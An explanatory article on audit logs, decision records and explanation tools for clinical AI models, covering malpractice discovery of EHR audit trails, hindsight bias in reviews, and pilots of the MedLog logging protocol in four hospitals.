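# Audit trail viewers and explanation dashboards for clinical AI decisions

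## What a record of an AI-supported decision is for

Clinicians keep patients' charts and place orders in an electronic health record (EHR). Many EHRs now also run AI models, which estimate a patient's risk, suggest a diagnosis or draft a note. The EHR automatically keeps an audit log, a time-stamped list of actions and who or what took them. An audit trail viewer is a screen or report that turns those entries into a readable history of one patient, one user or one decision. An explanation dashboard shows why a model gave its output, or how the model has performed over many patients. People use these tools when a model has influenced someone's care and they want to know, often much later, what happened and whether it was right.

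AI is common enough in medicine for such questions to be routine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding physicians used AI for at least one purpose in their practice in early 2026. ASTP (2025), the US government's health-IT office, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health record system in 2024.

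### A low score at ten past two

In an invented case, a 67-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. The ward's EHR runs a deterioration model, which uses vital signs and blood results to estimate how likely a patient is to become critically ill in the next twelve hours. At 02:10 the model runs on his data (one run on one set of inputs is a model invocation) and returns a score of 12 out of 100. Under ward policy, nurses call a doctor when the score reaches 40. The nurse opens the chart at 02:14, finds the man sweaty and a little confused, and does not call. At 02:50 the laboratory files a blood test result showing raised lactate, a warning sign of sepsis, and at 05:40 the man collapses.

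The hospital's review starts three weeks later. By then the vendor has updated the model, the lactate result is in the chart with the others from that night, and the risk panel shows only the latest score. The nurse remembers a low number but little else about the screen.

The hospital can give the reviewers the chart, the audit log, a model card and an explanation. A model card describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. An explanation is an account of why the model produced its output. Here it is a feature attribution, a number for each input showing how much that input raised or lowered the score. For a language model, it might be a reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer.

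| The reviewers' question | Chart | Audit log | Model card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model return at 02:10, and which version ran? | The score, if the EHR files it | The time of the run, if the EHR logs it | One version, perhaps not the one that ran | No |
| Which data went into that run? | All the night's results, late ones included | No | The kinds of input the model takes | The inputs, if someone saved the attribution |
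| What was on the nurse's screen? | No | Which page the nurse opened, and when | No | No |
| Why was the score low? | No | No | Known weak spots | An approximate answer |
| How far can a nurse rely on a low score? | No | No | Average test results | No |
| Why did the nurse not call? | Only if the nurse wrote a note | No | No | No |
| Was it acceptable not to call? | Some of the facts | Some of the timing | Some of the facts | Some of the facts, if the nurse had it that night |

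The model card is the easiest of these to overrate. Suppose it reports an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.82, the model gets the order wrong in 18% of such pairs, ignoring ties. The AUROC describes performance across a population, so it doesn't show whether 12 was a sensible score for this man. It also doesn't show how many of the patients who deteriorate score below 40, which is the figure the nurse most needed.

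An audit log has the reverse problem. It is exact about this patient but has almost no content. TechTarget, writing about business software rather than medicine, distinguishes an audit trail, which records users, times and approvals, from a decision trail, which also preserves the evidence available, the AI's output and what the human reviewer saw. The log entry for 02:14 gives a page and a time. Lawyers in malpractice suits already make considerable use of such entries, but this one doesn't include the number 12.

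The reviewers lack a decision record, which is everything the hospital keeps about one AI-supported decision: the inputs, the model version, the output, what the clinician saw, what the clinician did and the stated reason. MedLog, a proposed nine-field log entry for every use of a model, is one attempt to supply much of it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that a decision record should cite model cards and provenance (a record of where a piece of data came from and which people or systems made or changed it) as evidence, but that neither is a record of a particular decision. Organisations tend to keep the inputs and the outcome but lose track of which rule someone applied in between, to what material and with what limits. A good record must be true, and Brandes's test is that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can also explain the decision, see what it may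 support, work it out again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it.

A false record can pass a schema validator, a program that checks only a record's format. Brandes, an independent researcher, ran one on 164 deliberately damaged versions of three made-up records. It caught every missing required field but no other kind of damage, and it accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records or falsifying them. None of Brandes's examples concerns patient care.

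### Explaining, justifying and rationalising

Suppose the attribution survives, and it lists a normal temperature and normal blood pressure as the inputs that lowered the score. This explains the output but does not show that the nurse was right not to call. To show that, the hospital needs a justification, which consists of reasons why the decision was acceptable given what people knew when they made it. Retrospective justification means giving and testing such reasons after the decision, often after harm or a complaint. A rationalisation can look identical in writing, but it is a reason that someone supplies later because it makes the decision look good, whether or not it influenced the decision.

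*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) bases the difference between explaining and justifying on two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the donation service will test it. His motive explains the donation, but it is a bad reason because a test at his doctor's would have put nobody else at risk. Similarly, the score of 12 may be why the nurse did not call, but whether it was a good enough reason when the patient was sweaty and confused depends on ward policy, nursing standards and how far low scores should be trusted.

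Babic and colleagues criticise feature attributions, which they regard as rationalisations of a model's output. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single prediction after it has been made and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation. The linear model approximates the original only near that prediction, so the weights for one patient do not carry over to the next. Another method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Neither method shows how the model works internally.

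Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that attributions have value even though they only approximate the model. Human experts often give explanations that do not match how they reached a judgment, and people still rely on them. In their view, an attribution combined with facts about the model's reliability, training data and known failures gives a clinician evidence for accepting or overriding the model's recommendation.

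A review depends a good deal on when the explanation became available. If the attribution was on the screen at 02:14 and listed lactate as missing, the nurse could use it, and a reviewer can fairly ask whether the missing value should have prompted a call. If an engineer generated it three weeks later, it may help to repair the model, but it could not have informed the nurse's decision. Hatherley and colleagues' defence therefore covers explanations that clinicians had in front of them when they acted.

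Babic and colleagues think a decision can be justified after it is made, because a normative reason is good or bad regardless of when someone states it. Their model is an appeal court, which tests the reasons a trial judge gave and does not look for the judge's real motives. Brandes is stricter, arguing that a reason written down later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. Brandes draws on the precedent of US administrative law, where an agency defending a decision in court may elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones.

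The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In Babic and colleagues' analogy, the appeal court takes the facts from the trial as fixed. Similarly, a hospital can argue in week three that not calling was acceptable, and anyone can test that argument, as long as they use the facts as they stood at 02:14. But why this particular nurse did not call is a question about motive, and a note from that night is much better evidence of motive than a statement made after the collapse.

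### Judging the decision without the ending

The reviewers know that the man collapsed, and that knowledge distorts their judgment. People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it, which is called hindsight bias. They also tend to let the outcome influence how they judge the decision that came before it, which is called outcome bias.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, tested whether knowing a case's outcome changed how physicians rated the care and estimated the chance of a bad outcome. The 191 Dutch physicians, most of them in emergency medicine, read the same four cases, each randomly assigned a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% rated the care adequate when the outcome was good, 84% when none was given and 44% when it was bad. Physicians who read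 the bad outcome also put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who read no outcome. In a headache case with excellent care, however, the outcome made no difference.

Knowing the outcome also affects how doctors mark trainees. van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 supervisors six cases in which a trainee made a diagnostic oversight, varying only the patient's outcome. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered, above the Dutch pass mark of 6, and 5.25 when the patient came to harm.

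These experiments used short written cases. Real reviews take longer and involve more people, so the size of the effect on a real ward is uncertain. NHS England's *Patient safety incident investigation* (2022) recommends gathering several perspectives to reduce bias. In the abdominal pain experiment, physicians who did not know the outcome were nearly as generous as those who read a good one, which suggests that a viewer could help by showing one reviewer the case only up to 02:14. Neither experiment tested such a record, so its benefit is still a guess.

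Judging the nurse's response fairly would certainly require the screen as it stood at the time. A reviewer who opens the man's chart today finds the raised lactate in the same column as the midnight results, and has to remember that it arrived 36 minutes after the nurse looked. The risk panel now shows a score of 71, from a newer model and newer data, instead of the 12 the nurse saw.

Courts apply a similar rule, but it also covers what a physician should have known. A 2003 Alberta judgment, available on the legal-research site Alexi, holds that courts must judge physicians by the knowledge they ought reasonably to have had at the time. An American appeals court, in a ruling available on Justia, faulted an instruction that told jurors to go by the facts the doctor knew in 1979 and to ignore hindsight, because it confused what the doctor knew or should have known with which year's standard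 of care applied. Reviewers therefore need more than a picture of the nurse's screen. They also need whatever was one click away, such as an earlier set of observations or a pending blood test.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

The incident reviewers are only the first in the queue. Each of the people below has a different question about the same score.

- The treating clinician wants to know on the night whether the score is current and what data it lacks, and afterwards whether anything proves what was on the screen.
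- The patient, or the family, asks whether a model played a part and whether anyone weighed its output against the patient's own wishes.
- The incident reviewer asks what happened in what order, and what would prevent a repeat.
- The AI governance committee, the hospital group that approves and monitors models, asks whether this was one miss or a pattern.
- The compliance officer asks whether staff followed law and policy, and whether the hospital kept the records it had to keep.
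- The vendor asks whether the model worked as designed and whether the hospital fed it the right data.
- The regulator asks whether the product is safe in every hospital that runs it.
- The insurer asks whether its policy covers the claim and who else should pay.
- The patient's lawyer looks for a warning that someone missed, and the defence lawyer for proof that the decision was reasonable on the facts of that night.

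Hospital software is least likely to cover the patient's questions about a decision. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a medical decision is justifiable to a patient only if it fits the patient's values and the patient can see that it does. A list of vital signs and weights neither establishes that fit nor shows it to the patient.

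Several of these people also have reasons to want different records. According to the law firm Jones Walker in Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), US malpractice claims over AI typically involve the clinician, the institution and the software's developer, and existing liability policies may not adequately cover such claims. The vendor will want a log of the missing input if the model ran without a recent blood result, while the hospital will want a log if the result was there and the score was still 12. A record that only one party can write or edit will do little to settle a dispute between them.

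There is little evidence on what health professionals want from such a record. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked 42 people in the UK about draft guidance in May and June 2024. Only 13 were health professionals and 19 were patients, and the published ratings do not separate the groups. Of the 42, 37 rated accountability, meaning that a professional can fully justify a decision to use an AI, as essential or important, and 34 rated adequate record keeping about AI use the same way. Respondents saw records as useful for later treatment, for checking the AI's performance and for litigation.

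A respondent who wrote as a patient made the clearest demand for "a paper trail documenting the reasoning behind each decision". Respondents who wrote as clinicians had other concerns. One objected to carrying responsibility for tools that people "who have never seen a patient" bring in, with no workable alternative. Another wanted error reporting to be simple enough for staff under heavy time pressure.

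Smith and Ives recruited through social media and existing networks of people interested in AI, and they present the survey as a pilot whose results cannot be generalized to a wider population. Respondents also rated each item separately and did not have to weigh a fuller record against time with patients, so the high ratings do not show how much documentation a nurse on a night shift would accept.

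## Existing audit logs in malpractice suits

US hospitals keep audit logs because the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on the confidentiality of health data, requires them to. The rule's standard on audit controls, 45 CFR 164.312(b), calls for mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system that contains or uses electronic patient data (eCFR). A companion provision in *45 C.F.R. Subpart C* requires regular review of the logs. D3Rx's compliance guide, *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard*, notes that the rule does not specify which events a hospital must log, what it must keep or for how long.

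What the logs contain largely reflects the rule's purpose. A hospital that suspects a clerk of reading a neighbour's chart needs to know who opened it, when and from which computer, but not what number was on the screen. Malpractice lawyers use the same log for a different purpose and often find that it lacks the information they want.

### Reading an extract

In *Meherg v. Rush University Medical Center* (2025), the Illinois Appellate Court described what lawyers found when Rush, a Chicago hospital, let them inspect its Epic electronic health record system. The access log showed the date and time, the user, the workstation and the module (the part of the record that the user opened). A separate "audit trail viewer" also showed the type of action, such as viewing, printing or modifying, and in some cases the hospital visit it belonged to. Neither showed what a modification had changed.

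The extract below uses similar columns for the man who collapsed on the surgical ward. Like the rest of his case, it is invented.

| Time | User | Workstation | Action | Patient | Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | Background program | Server | Modify | 30718 | Risk scores |
| 02:14:20 | Night nurse | Ward cart 2 | View | 30718 | Summary page |
| 02:14:29 | Night nurse | Ward cart 2 | View | 30718 | Vital signs |
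| 02:31:50 | Night nurse | Ward desktop 1 | Modify | 30718 | Vital signs |
| 02:50:12 | Laboratory link | Server | Modify | 30718 | Test results |
| 06:12:37 | Night nurse | Ward desktop 1 | Modify | 30718 | Nursing note |

At 02:10 the program that runs the deterioration model wrote to the man's risk scores. The log entry doesn't include the score of 12, the model's version or the input data. An EHR that logs only human users wouldn't have the entry.

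At 02:14:20 someone using the nurse's login opened the summary page. It was probably the nurse, but a colleague can use a computer that someone else has left logged in. Dean Sittig, an informatics professor who sometimes testifies as an expert witness, warns about this in *Mitigating Audit Log-Related Risk in Medical Professional Liability Cases*, a podcast from the American Society for Healthcare Risk Management. The log then records the actions under the wrong name, and a year later it can be impossible to work out whose they were.

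The same login opened the vital signs nine seconds after the summary page, so the nurse probably had the summary on screen for nine seconds at most. Lawyers treat such gaps as important. Sittig recalls a radiologist whose log showed eight seconds on a CT scan with hundreds of images, which "didn't look good". Nine seconds is long enough to read a two-digit score, but the nurse could still have overlooked it.

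An audit log entry stamped 02:31 shows when the nurse typed in a set of vital signs, which the nurse may have taken at 02:15. Sittig gives the example of a blood pressure that a nurse measures at noon and enters at 12:05. The difference can matter a good deal when a patient is deteriorating quickly.

The 02:50 entry helps the defence most because, together with the time on the laboratory report, it shows that the nurse looked at the chart before the raised lactate appeared there. A plaintiff's lawyer would focus on the 06:12 entry, which shows that the nurse changed a note half an hour after the collapse. The change might be a routine account of the emergency or a newly written reason for not calling a doctor. To find out, the lawyer needs the note's revision history, which shows each version of the text.

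### Getting hold of the log in New York

American courts usually call the log an audit trail. Plaintiffs ask for it during discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant material, and hospitals often object.

*Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), from the New York Supreme Court, Monroe County (a trial court), is a typical dispute over an audit log. In November 2013, a woman with severe abdominal pain, vomiting and a history of bowel obstructions went to the hospital. According to the complaint, staff diagnosed constipation and sent her home after five or six hours without a doctor having seen her. She died the next day of a twisted bowel. The chart didn't indicate whether the emergency department's attending physician had ever reviewed her records and plan of care, and her family's lawyers wanted to use the audit log to find out.

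The hospital argued that the log was irrelevant, that the request was a fishing expedition, and that the plaintiff had no right to the log without first disputing the authenticity of the chart. It also argued that the log would leave out everything the physician did away from the computer. The judge agreed that it would, but did not consider this a reason to refuse the request. The log would still show whether the physician opened the record, and the plaintiff's lawyer could seek sworn testimony about that. The judge also rejected the fishing expedition argument, because the plaintiff had a specific reason for requesting the log and had asked for only one document, which federal and state law require the hospital to have. The judge gave the hospital 30 days to produce it.

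The hospital's authenticity argument came from a 2015 trial ruling in another New York case, *Vargas v. Lee*. The patient had foot surgery at Wyckoff Heights Medical Center on 1 May 2012 and eventually lost his leg below the knee. He alleged that staff had been slow to treat the loss of blood supply after the operation, and he asked for the audit log for the 17 days starting with the surgery. In the 2015 ruling, the trial court refused because he had not shown that the log was necessary and useful. He tried again with evidence that the hospital had held back part of his file after saying it had provided everything. Wyckoff then handed over more than 1,400 pages and argued that the log would duplicate them and be too burdensome to compile, and the trial court refused again.

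An appeals court reversed that refusal in March 2019, holding that the plaintiff only had to show the log was reasonably likely to yield relevant evidence. The log would bear on the timing and substance of his care after surgery and help his lawyers check whether the chart was complete and unaltered. As evidence of burden, the hospital offered a statement from its head of information technology that the work would be "time-consuming", which the court found inadequate.

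*Gilbert* and *Vargas* settled only whether the plaintiff could see the log. Neither court decided whether the care was negligent.

New York judges still differ over how much a plaintiff must show to obtain an audit log. One refused to order production because the plaintiff had not shown "beyond mere conjecture" that the log held relevant information unavailable from the chart or from testimony. In April 2026 another ordered production where a doctor and a patient's widow sharply disagreed about what the hospital knew of the patient's suicidal history. That judge thought the log might show when care was given, who gave it, and whether staff wrote their entries at the time. A plaintiff who can point to a specific contradiction seems to do much better than one who simply wants to look at the log. The defence firm Marshall Dennehey's *Pandora's Box* also lists a 2016 refusal by a federal court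 in Kentucky.

### When the hospital doesn't know what it has

Several of these disputes are prolonged because the parties disagree about what the log is. In *Meherg*, a mother sued Rush over brain damage that her son suffered around the time of his birth in 2014. In January 2019 she asked for records of who had done what in the charts, and when. Rush produced access logs, which it called audit trails. They showed who had opened each record but not whether anyone had changed it. Rush said that the printed chart already contained every version of every note, and that its software at the time could not log word-for-word changes.

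The trial judge ordered an inspection of the live system. At the inspection, in February 2020, a Rush officer mentioned the audit trail viewer under oath and opened it. Rush handed over the exported data that December. In January 2022 the judge struck out the hospital's defence and entered judgment against it on liability, without a trial on the medical care. The Illinois Supreme Court later ordered that judgment replaced with a $50 contempt penalty so that Rush could appeal. In May 2025 the appeals court threw out the contempt finding, concluding that the evidence did not support the finding that Rush had withheld the revisions. Rush had failed to disclose records from a separate system, but no court order had covered them.

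Articles published before the reversal can be misleading on this point. *Sanctions against health system demonstrate that it's time to get serious* (2022) presents the liability judgment as a nightmare scenario for a health system and says that malpractice cases now contain one claim about the medicine and another about the EHR. An article for plaintiffs' lawyers in the magazine OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023) says the judge was "frankly infuriated" by Rush's conduct. The reversal makes the case a weaker warning about sanctions, but the six years spent arguing over a log still show how costly such a dispute can be.

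Illinois courts continue to allow inspections. In *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025), the same appeals court upheld in part and vacated in part an order letting the plaintiff's consultant watch a hospital extract its log data without filters. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025), the court found that the trial judge had rightly relied on the ordinary rules of discovery rather than federal regulations.

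How long a log survives is just as uncertain. Rush could still extract entries from December 2013 more than six years later. The April 2026 order in New York covers entries from August 2015 to June 2016, roughly a decade old. In *Harms v Lewis* (2026), from the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, hospital representatives said in sworn statements that the logs were no longer available. When lawyers questioned them in person, their answers contradicted parts of those statements, suggested that some of the data might still exist, and showed that they did not know the hospital's retention policies very well. The court upheld an order to produce the policies, witnesses who knew them, and the logs.

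In the ASHRM podcast, Sittig advises risk managers to find out what their audit logs record before anyone sues. Someone should watch a physician enter an order, open a result and send a message, and then check what the log recorded. He also warns against producing several copies of a log over the years, because they generally differ slightly and make the hospital look as if it doesn't know what it is doing. Rush's access reports, for example, came from a second database that copied the live system once a day.

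### What an expert can establish

*Identifying a Clinical Informatics or Electronic Health Record Expert Witness* (Sittig and Wright, 2023) lists twelve questions that lawyers bring to EHR experts. Most concern events: who made an entry, whether someone modified it, how long a clinician was on a screen, when a result became available and when someone reviewed it. Others concern how the EHR is supposed to work and whether an error in its design or use led to harm.

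Alerts and other decision support fall mainly under those last two. Sittig and Wright say that lawyers often need additional expertise when such tools may have contributed to an injury. Suppose the ward's EHR shows a sepsis warning whenever someone opens a chart with a raised lactate. If the log showed that the nurse opened the man's chart at 03:20, an expert who knew about that setting could testify that the warning should have appeared. But the expert would be inferring this from how the software normally behaves, and would be wrong if the hospital had switched the warning off that month or showed it only to doctors.

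Audit logs are better evidence that nobody opened a result than that someone read it carefully. The cases Sittig finds most glaring involve abnormal results that nobody followed up. In one, a CT scan of the stomach happened to show a small mass in the lung. The radiologist reported it, but the patient had already gone home and returned two years later with lung cancer. If the log has no record of anyone opening such a report, Sittig thinks the hospital has "no way of winning". But a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody knew about the result, since a colleague may have passed it on by telephone.

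A log entry for an opened page doesn't show that the clinician scrolled down to the risk panel, read the number or gave it any weight. A review of log research, *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, says that researchers have to check their conclusions against real behaviour, ideally by watching clinicians and timing them. A malpractice expert can't observe care that took place years earlier. The *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* adds that EHR vendors differ in what they record and in how much detail, and that studies have found logs inaccurate to varying degrees.

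Sittig compares the log to holiday snapshots. Someone still has to fill in what happened between them, usually by asking the people who were there. The log can't show why those people acted as they did, and he notes that in a malpractice case intent is often what everyone wants to establish.

### How each side uses it

Plaintiffs' lawyers value the log because the clinician doesn't write it. A doctor can add a reassuring sentence to a note after a patient dies, but the software will record the time of the change, and Sittig thinks almost nobody working in a hospital could prevent this. The log can therefore expose a late entry that looks on paper as if it was written at the time. OTLA Trial Lawyer recommends that the hospital's representative log in with the clinician's credentials during an inspection, so that the lawyers see what the clinician saw at the time of treatment. This might reproduce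 the clinician's page layout, but it wouldn't restore the man's score of 12.

Defence lawyers and insurers complain that the log shows actions without their clinical setting. Newton (2022), writing for the malpractice insurer Curi in *Audit Trails Are Watching You*, says plaintiffs' lawyers increasingly build a story from log data that attacks the clinician's character rather than the care. Curi's *How to Limit Liability Risk Through Thoughtful Interaction With EHR* tells doctors that some systems record every keystroke. A jury could unfairly see a nurse as careless for spending nine seconds on a page, even if the nurse spent the next ten minutes at the bedside, where nothing gets logged. Still, the complaint is about how the log is interpreted, and the better answer is usually more context, such as staffing that night and the other patients on the ward.

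The log can also protect clinicians. PLUS (2025), a society for liability insurers, says that clear access logs strengthen the defence when a plaintiff alleges that someone altered or destroyed records. If the nurse's 06:12 edit only added the time of the emergency call, the log and the revision history together would refute that accusation. The log also records when the hospital's own investigators, such as lawyers or risk managers, open a chart or its log. The standards body ASTM holds that these visits are not privileged and that the hospital must disclose them.

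### Logs of AI tools

These rulings concern disputes over notes, results and who opened a chart. None mentions an AI tool, so they don't show whether any court has decided a malpractice case based on an AI tool's logs.

The reasoning in *Gilbert* would extend fairly easily to a model's output. The judge relied on an earlier federal decision that held such data relevant when a case depends on "who received what information and when". A risk score on a nurse's screen is information that someone received at a particular time. A plaintiff who alleged that the nurse had ignored a high score, or trusted a low one, would have a good argument for obtaining any record of that score.

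A harder problem is that the record may not exist. The logs in *Meherg* had no column for a model's version, its inputs or its score, and discovery can't recover data that nobody saved. Some of it may be in the chart or on the vendor's servers, but Sittig's experience with other equipment is discouraging. Infusion pumps and laboratory systems have their own logs, but hospitals keep them for less time, and some devices' entries are hard to tie to a particular patient or user. Malpractice cases often reach investigators two or three years after the event, by which time a vendor could have replaced the model several times.

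## MedLog: a log entry for every use of a model

MedLog is a proposed software protocol for hospitals to record the model details that ordinary EHR logs usually leave out. A team led from Harvard Medical School first posted it in October 2025. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), a notice from one of the Harvard groups behind the protocol, reports four pilots in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam.

The idea for MedLog comes from syslog, which lets network equipment and programs send messages about events to a central server. An engineer can use it to trace a fault through machines from several manufacturers. Hospitals have no equivalent for AI. MedLog would give them one record for each use of a model, whether the output goes to a clinician, a patient, another model or an automated process.

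### Building a record

Each record has nine fields. In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman is in intensive care after emergency surgery. A model recalculates her risk of circulatory failure every five minutes, and at 03:25 it raises an alarm.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for this alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifiers, time and system details | Run 8841, 03:25:00, intensive care server |
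| Model | The model and version that ran | Circulatory failure model 3.2, alarm threshold 0.60 |
| User | Who or what used the model | Scheduled program; alarms go to the nurse at bed 7 |
| Target | The person the output concerns | Patient 55120, current stay |
| Inputs | The data the model received | Mean blood pressure 68 mmHg (03:24), heart rate 112 (03:24), lactate 1.6 mmol/L (21:40) |
| Artifacts | Material from inside the run | Feature attribution: falling blood pressure raised the score most |
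| Outputs | What the model returned and the software displayed | Risk 0.71; alarm on the bedside screen at 03:25:04 |
| Outcomes | What happened afterwards | Lactate 3.1 mmol/L at 04:10; drug to raise blood pressure started at 04:40 |
| Feedback | What users thought of the output | Nurse pressed "useful" at 04:52 |

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, an early technical description (version 0.0.1), has the hospital's software build this record in successive messages. The software sends the first message when the run begins, with the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages add artifacts, displayed content, outcomes and feedback. All messages from a run share an identifier, and each has its own timestamp. Messages are write-once, so correcting one means sending another, and the original stays.

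The opening message is sent before the result, so a failed run still leaves a record. If the model had crashed at 03:25, a reviewer would find inputs without an output and could tell that the model had started. To keep logging from delaying alerts, the developers suggest that software add to the record in the background. A missing output could therefore also mean that a message got lost.

Outcomes can arrive much later. If the woman dies on another ward twelve days after the alarm, the hospital can add her death to the log without changing what it recorded at 03:25. A viewer could then hide the later messages from a reviewer to try to limit outcome bias. This depends on software linking the messages correctly, but version 0.0.1 does not require the run identifier. A hospital that left out the identifier could struggle to match an outcome to the right alarm.

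If the surgical ward had used MedLog, its reviewers would have the score of 12, the model version and the inputs, including the absence of a recent lactate result. They would still need the ordinary audit log to see that someone opened the chart at 02:14, because the outputs field records what the software displayed, not what the nurse looked at. None of the nine fields is for recording the clinician's reasons. The feedback field comes closest, but a nurse who presses "useful" is rating the model, not explaining a decision.

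### Bern: a falling score and an old blood test

The most detailed pilot took place in the adult intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. The model there, BEACON, predicts circulatory and respiratory failure from bedside measurements and laboratory results. The hospital was already running a randomised trial to test whether BEACON's alerts improve survival and reduce the severity of organ failure. For three months, MedLog recorded every prediction for the 212 patients in the trial's alert group. This produced 223,840 records, or more than a thousand per patient.

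The records soon showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after a patient's admission, so the developers added a rule that suppresses early alarms. BEACON also suppresses further alarms for a set period after each alarm, and the period lengthens for patients who stay at high risk. A reviewer could therefore see a high score at a time when no alarm sounded. A viewer has to show scores and alarms separately so that the reviewer doesn't wrongly conclude that a nurse ignored an alarm.

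A second finding relevant to the surgical patient concerns lactate, a BEACON input that staff measure only when someone orders a test. The developers grouped records from the eight hours before a circulatory failure by the age of the last lactate result. As the result aged, the mean predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, although all these patients were about to deteriorate.

According to its developers, BEACON partly treats a recent test as a sign that clinicians are worried, so going hours without one lowers the score. A nurse who sees the score fall may think the patient is improving when only the age of a blood test has changed.

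Researchers had anticipated this effect during BEACON's development and found it minor, but their analysis left out moments when lactate or blood pressure was missing, which is when the data go stale. The Bern finding is also limited because its 8,718 records come from only 72 patients, and records five minutes apart from the same patient are far from independent.

Alarms may also change the data that BEACON later receives. Clinicians ordered a lactate test in 74% of the four-hour periods after an alarm, compared with 60% of matched periods without one. After adjustment for the time since the last test, patients who had just triggered an alarm got tests at 1.84 times the rate of those who had not (hazard ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

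The developers caution that this does not show alarms cause tests. A doctor and the model may notice the same deterioration independently, and the doctor would have ordered the test anyway. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the general point that an audit trail can verify the order of events without showing that one caused another. In the invented record, the new lactate result comes 45 minutes after the alarm, but nothing in the nine fields proves that the nurse ordered the test because of the alarm.

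If alarms do prompt tests, the two findings could reinforce each other. A patient who triggers an alarm gets a fresh lactate result for the next score, while a patient who doesn't may go longer without a test, and their score then falls further. The pilot did not test for such a loop, but the possibility is a good reason to show the age of every input next to its value. At 03:25, "lactate 1.6, taken 5 hours 45 minutes ago" is much less reassuring than "lactate 1.6".

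### Ho Chi Minh City: what an ignored alert means

At the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, MedLog logged the use of a model that checks for worsening tetanus using the pulse waveform from a wearable sensor. The pilot covered 15 patients and produced 3,406 records. A clinician annotated 1,105 of them in real time, for example as true progression, an unexplained alert or a hospital-acquired infection.

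The software classed an alert as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and as "ignored" if not. The clinician was more likely to ignore alerts for patients with the most severe tetanus. The developers suggest this could reflect alert fatigue, uncertainty about what the alert meant, or the patient's condition already being obvious. The label "ignored" covers all three explanations, although an incident reviewer would judge them very differently. The alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patients, so the pilot provides little evidence of how staff responsible for a patient would respond.

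The analysis of one patient shows how easily hindsight can enter a record. Less than six hours before the patient progressed to the most severe grade, the clinician dismissed five alerts or marked them uncertain. The developers later reclassified these alerts as "retrospectively validated". This relabeling is reasonable for studying the model, but in a review of the clinician it would make an uncertain judgment look like a mistake. A viewer should display the original annotation and keep any later label separate.

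Alerts also remained frequent while patients were recovering. Over 70% of the patients in the tetanus training data came from studies of roughly the first five days in hospital, so the data covered little of the recovery period. A clinician who knew this would have had a decent reason to discount an alert in the third week. To give clinicians that information, the individual record would need a link to a description of the training data.

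Both systems used MedLog, but the Vietnamese one created a record only when the model's predicted probability passed 50%, while Bern's kept every prediction. Only Bern's approach would have preserved a score like the surgical patient's 12. A low score can lead to harm because nobody acts on it, so a hospital that logs only alerts will have no record of the patients its model wrongly scored as low risk.

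### San Diego and New York: answers that vary and errors that hide

At University of California San Diego Health, a language model helps complete SEP-1, a 63-step US quality report on sepsis care that staff traditionally fill in by reading charts. Over three months, MedLog recorded 3,766 runs of the model for 48 patients. The system sampled seven answers each time and used the majority answer. Repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average.

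Agreement was highest for facts that someone had written down, such as whether the patient had refused treatment (98.9%). It was lower when the model had to interpret notes, at 88.4% for severe sepsis and 86.4% for infection. For 36.6% of patients, at least one answer differed on whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital.

These figures measure how consistent the model's answers are, not how accurate, since seven identical answers can all be wrong. They do show why rerunning a language model can't reliably reconstruct a decision: even with the same version and notes, it may give a different answer from the one the clinician saw. A decision record therefore has to contain the original answer. If the system took a vote, the record should also contain the votes, because a four-to-three majority for severe sepsis would give a clinician more reason to check than a unanimous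 one.

The largest pilot, at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, followed a model from the EHR company Epic that predicts which patients will miss appointments. Schedulers can use the prediction to decide whether to call a patient or book two people into one slot. The pilot produced 2,914,264 records for 791,319 patients between May and December 2025.

The model's overall AUROC was a modest 0.646, and its errors were much larger in unusual circumstances. It predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening clinics had a different mix of services from daytime ones, with far more women's health appointments. During severe weather, missed appointments rose by 5.46 percentage points on average, and the AUROC fell by as much as 0.084. Someone reviewing a decision about an evening appointment needs to see how the model performs in the evenings, because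 the overall figure would mislead them.

A similar problem occurred at Bern, where the AUROC for predicting circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. A viewer that displays a performance figure should show the figure for patients like the current one, along with the number of cases it is based on.

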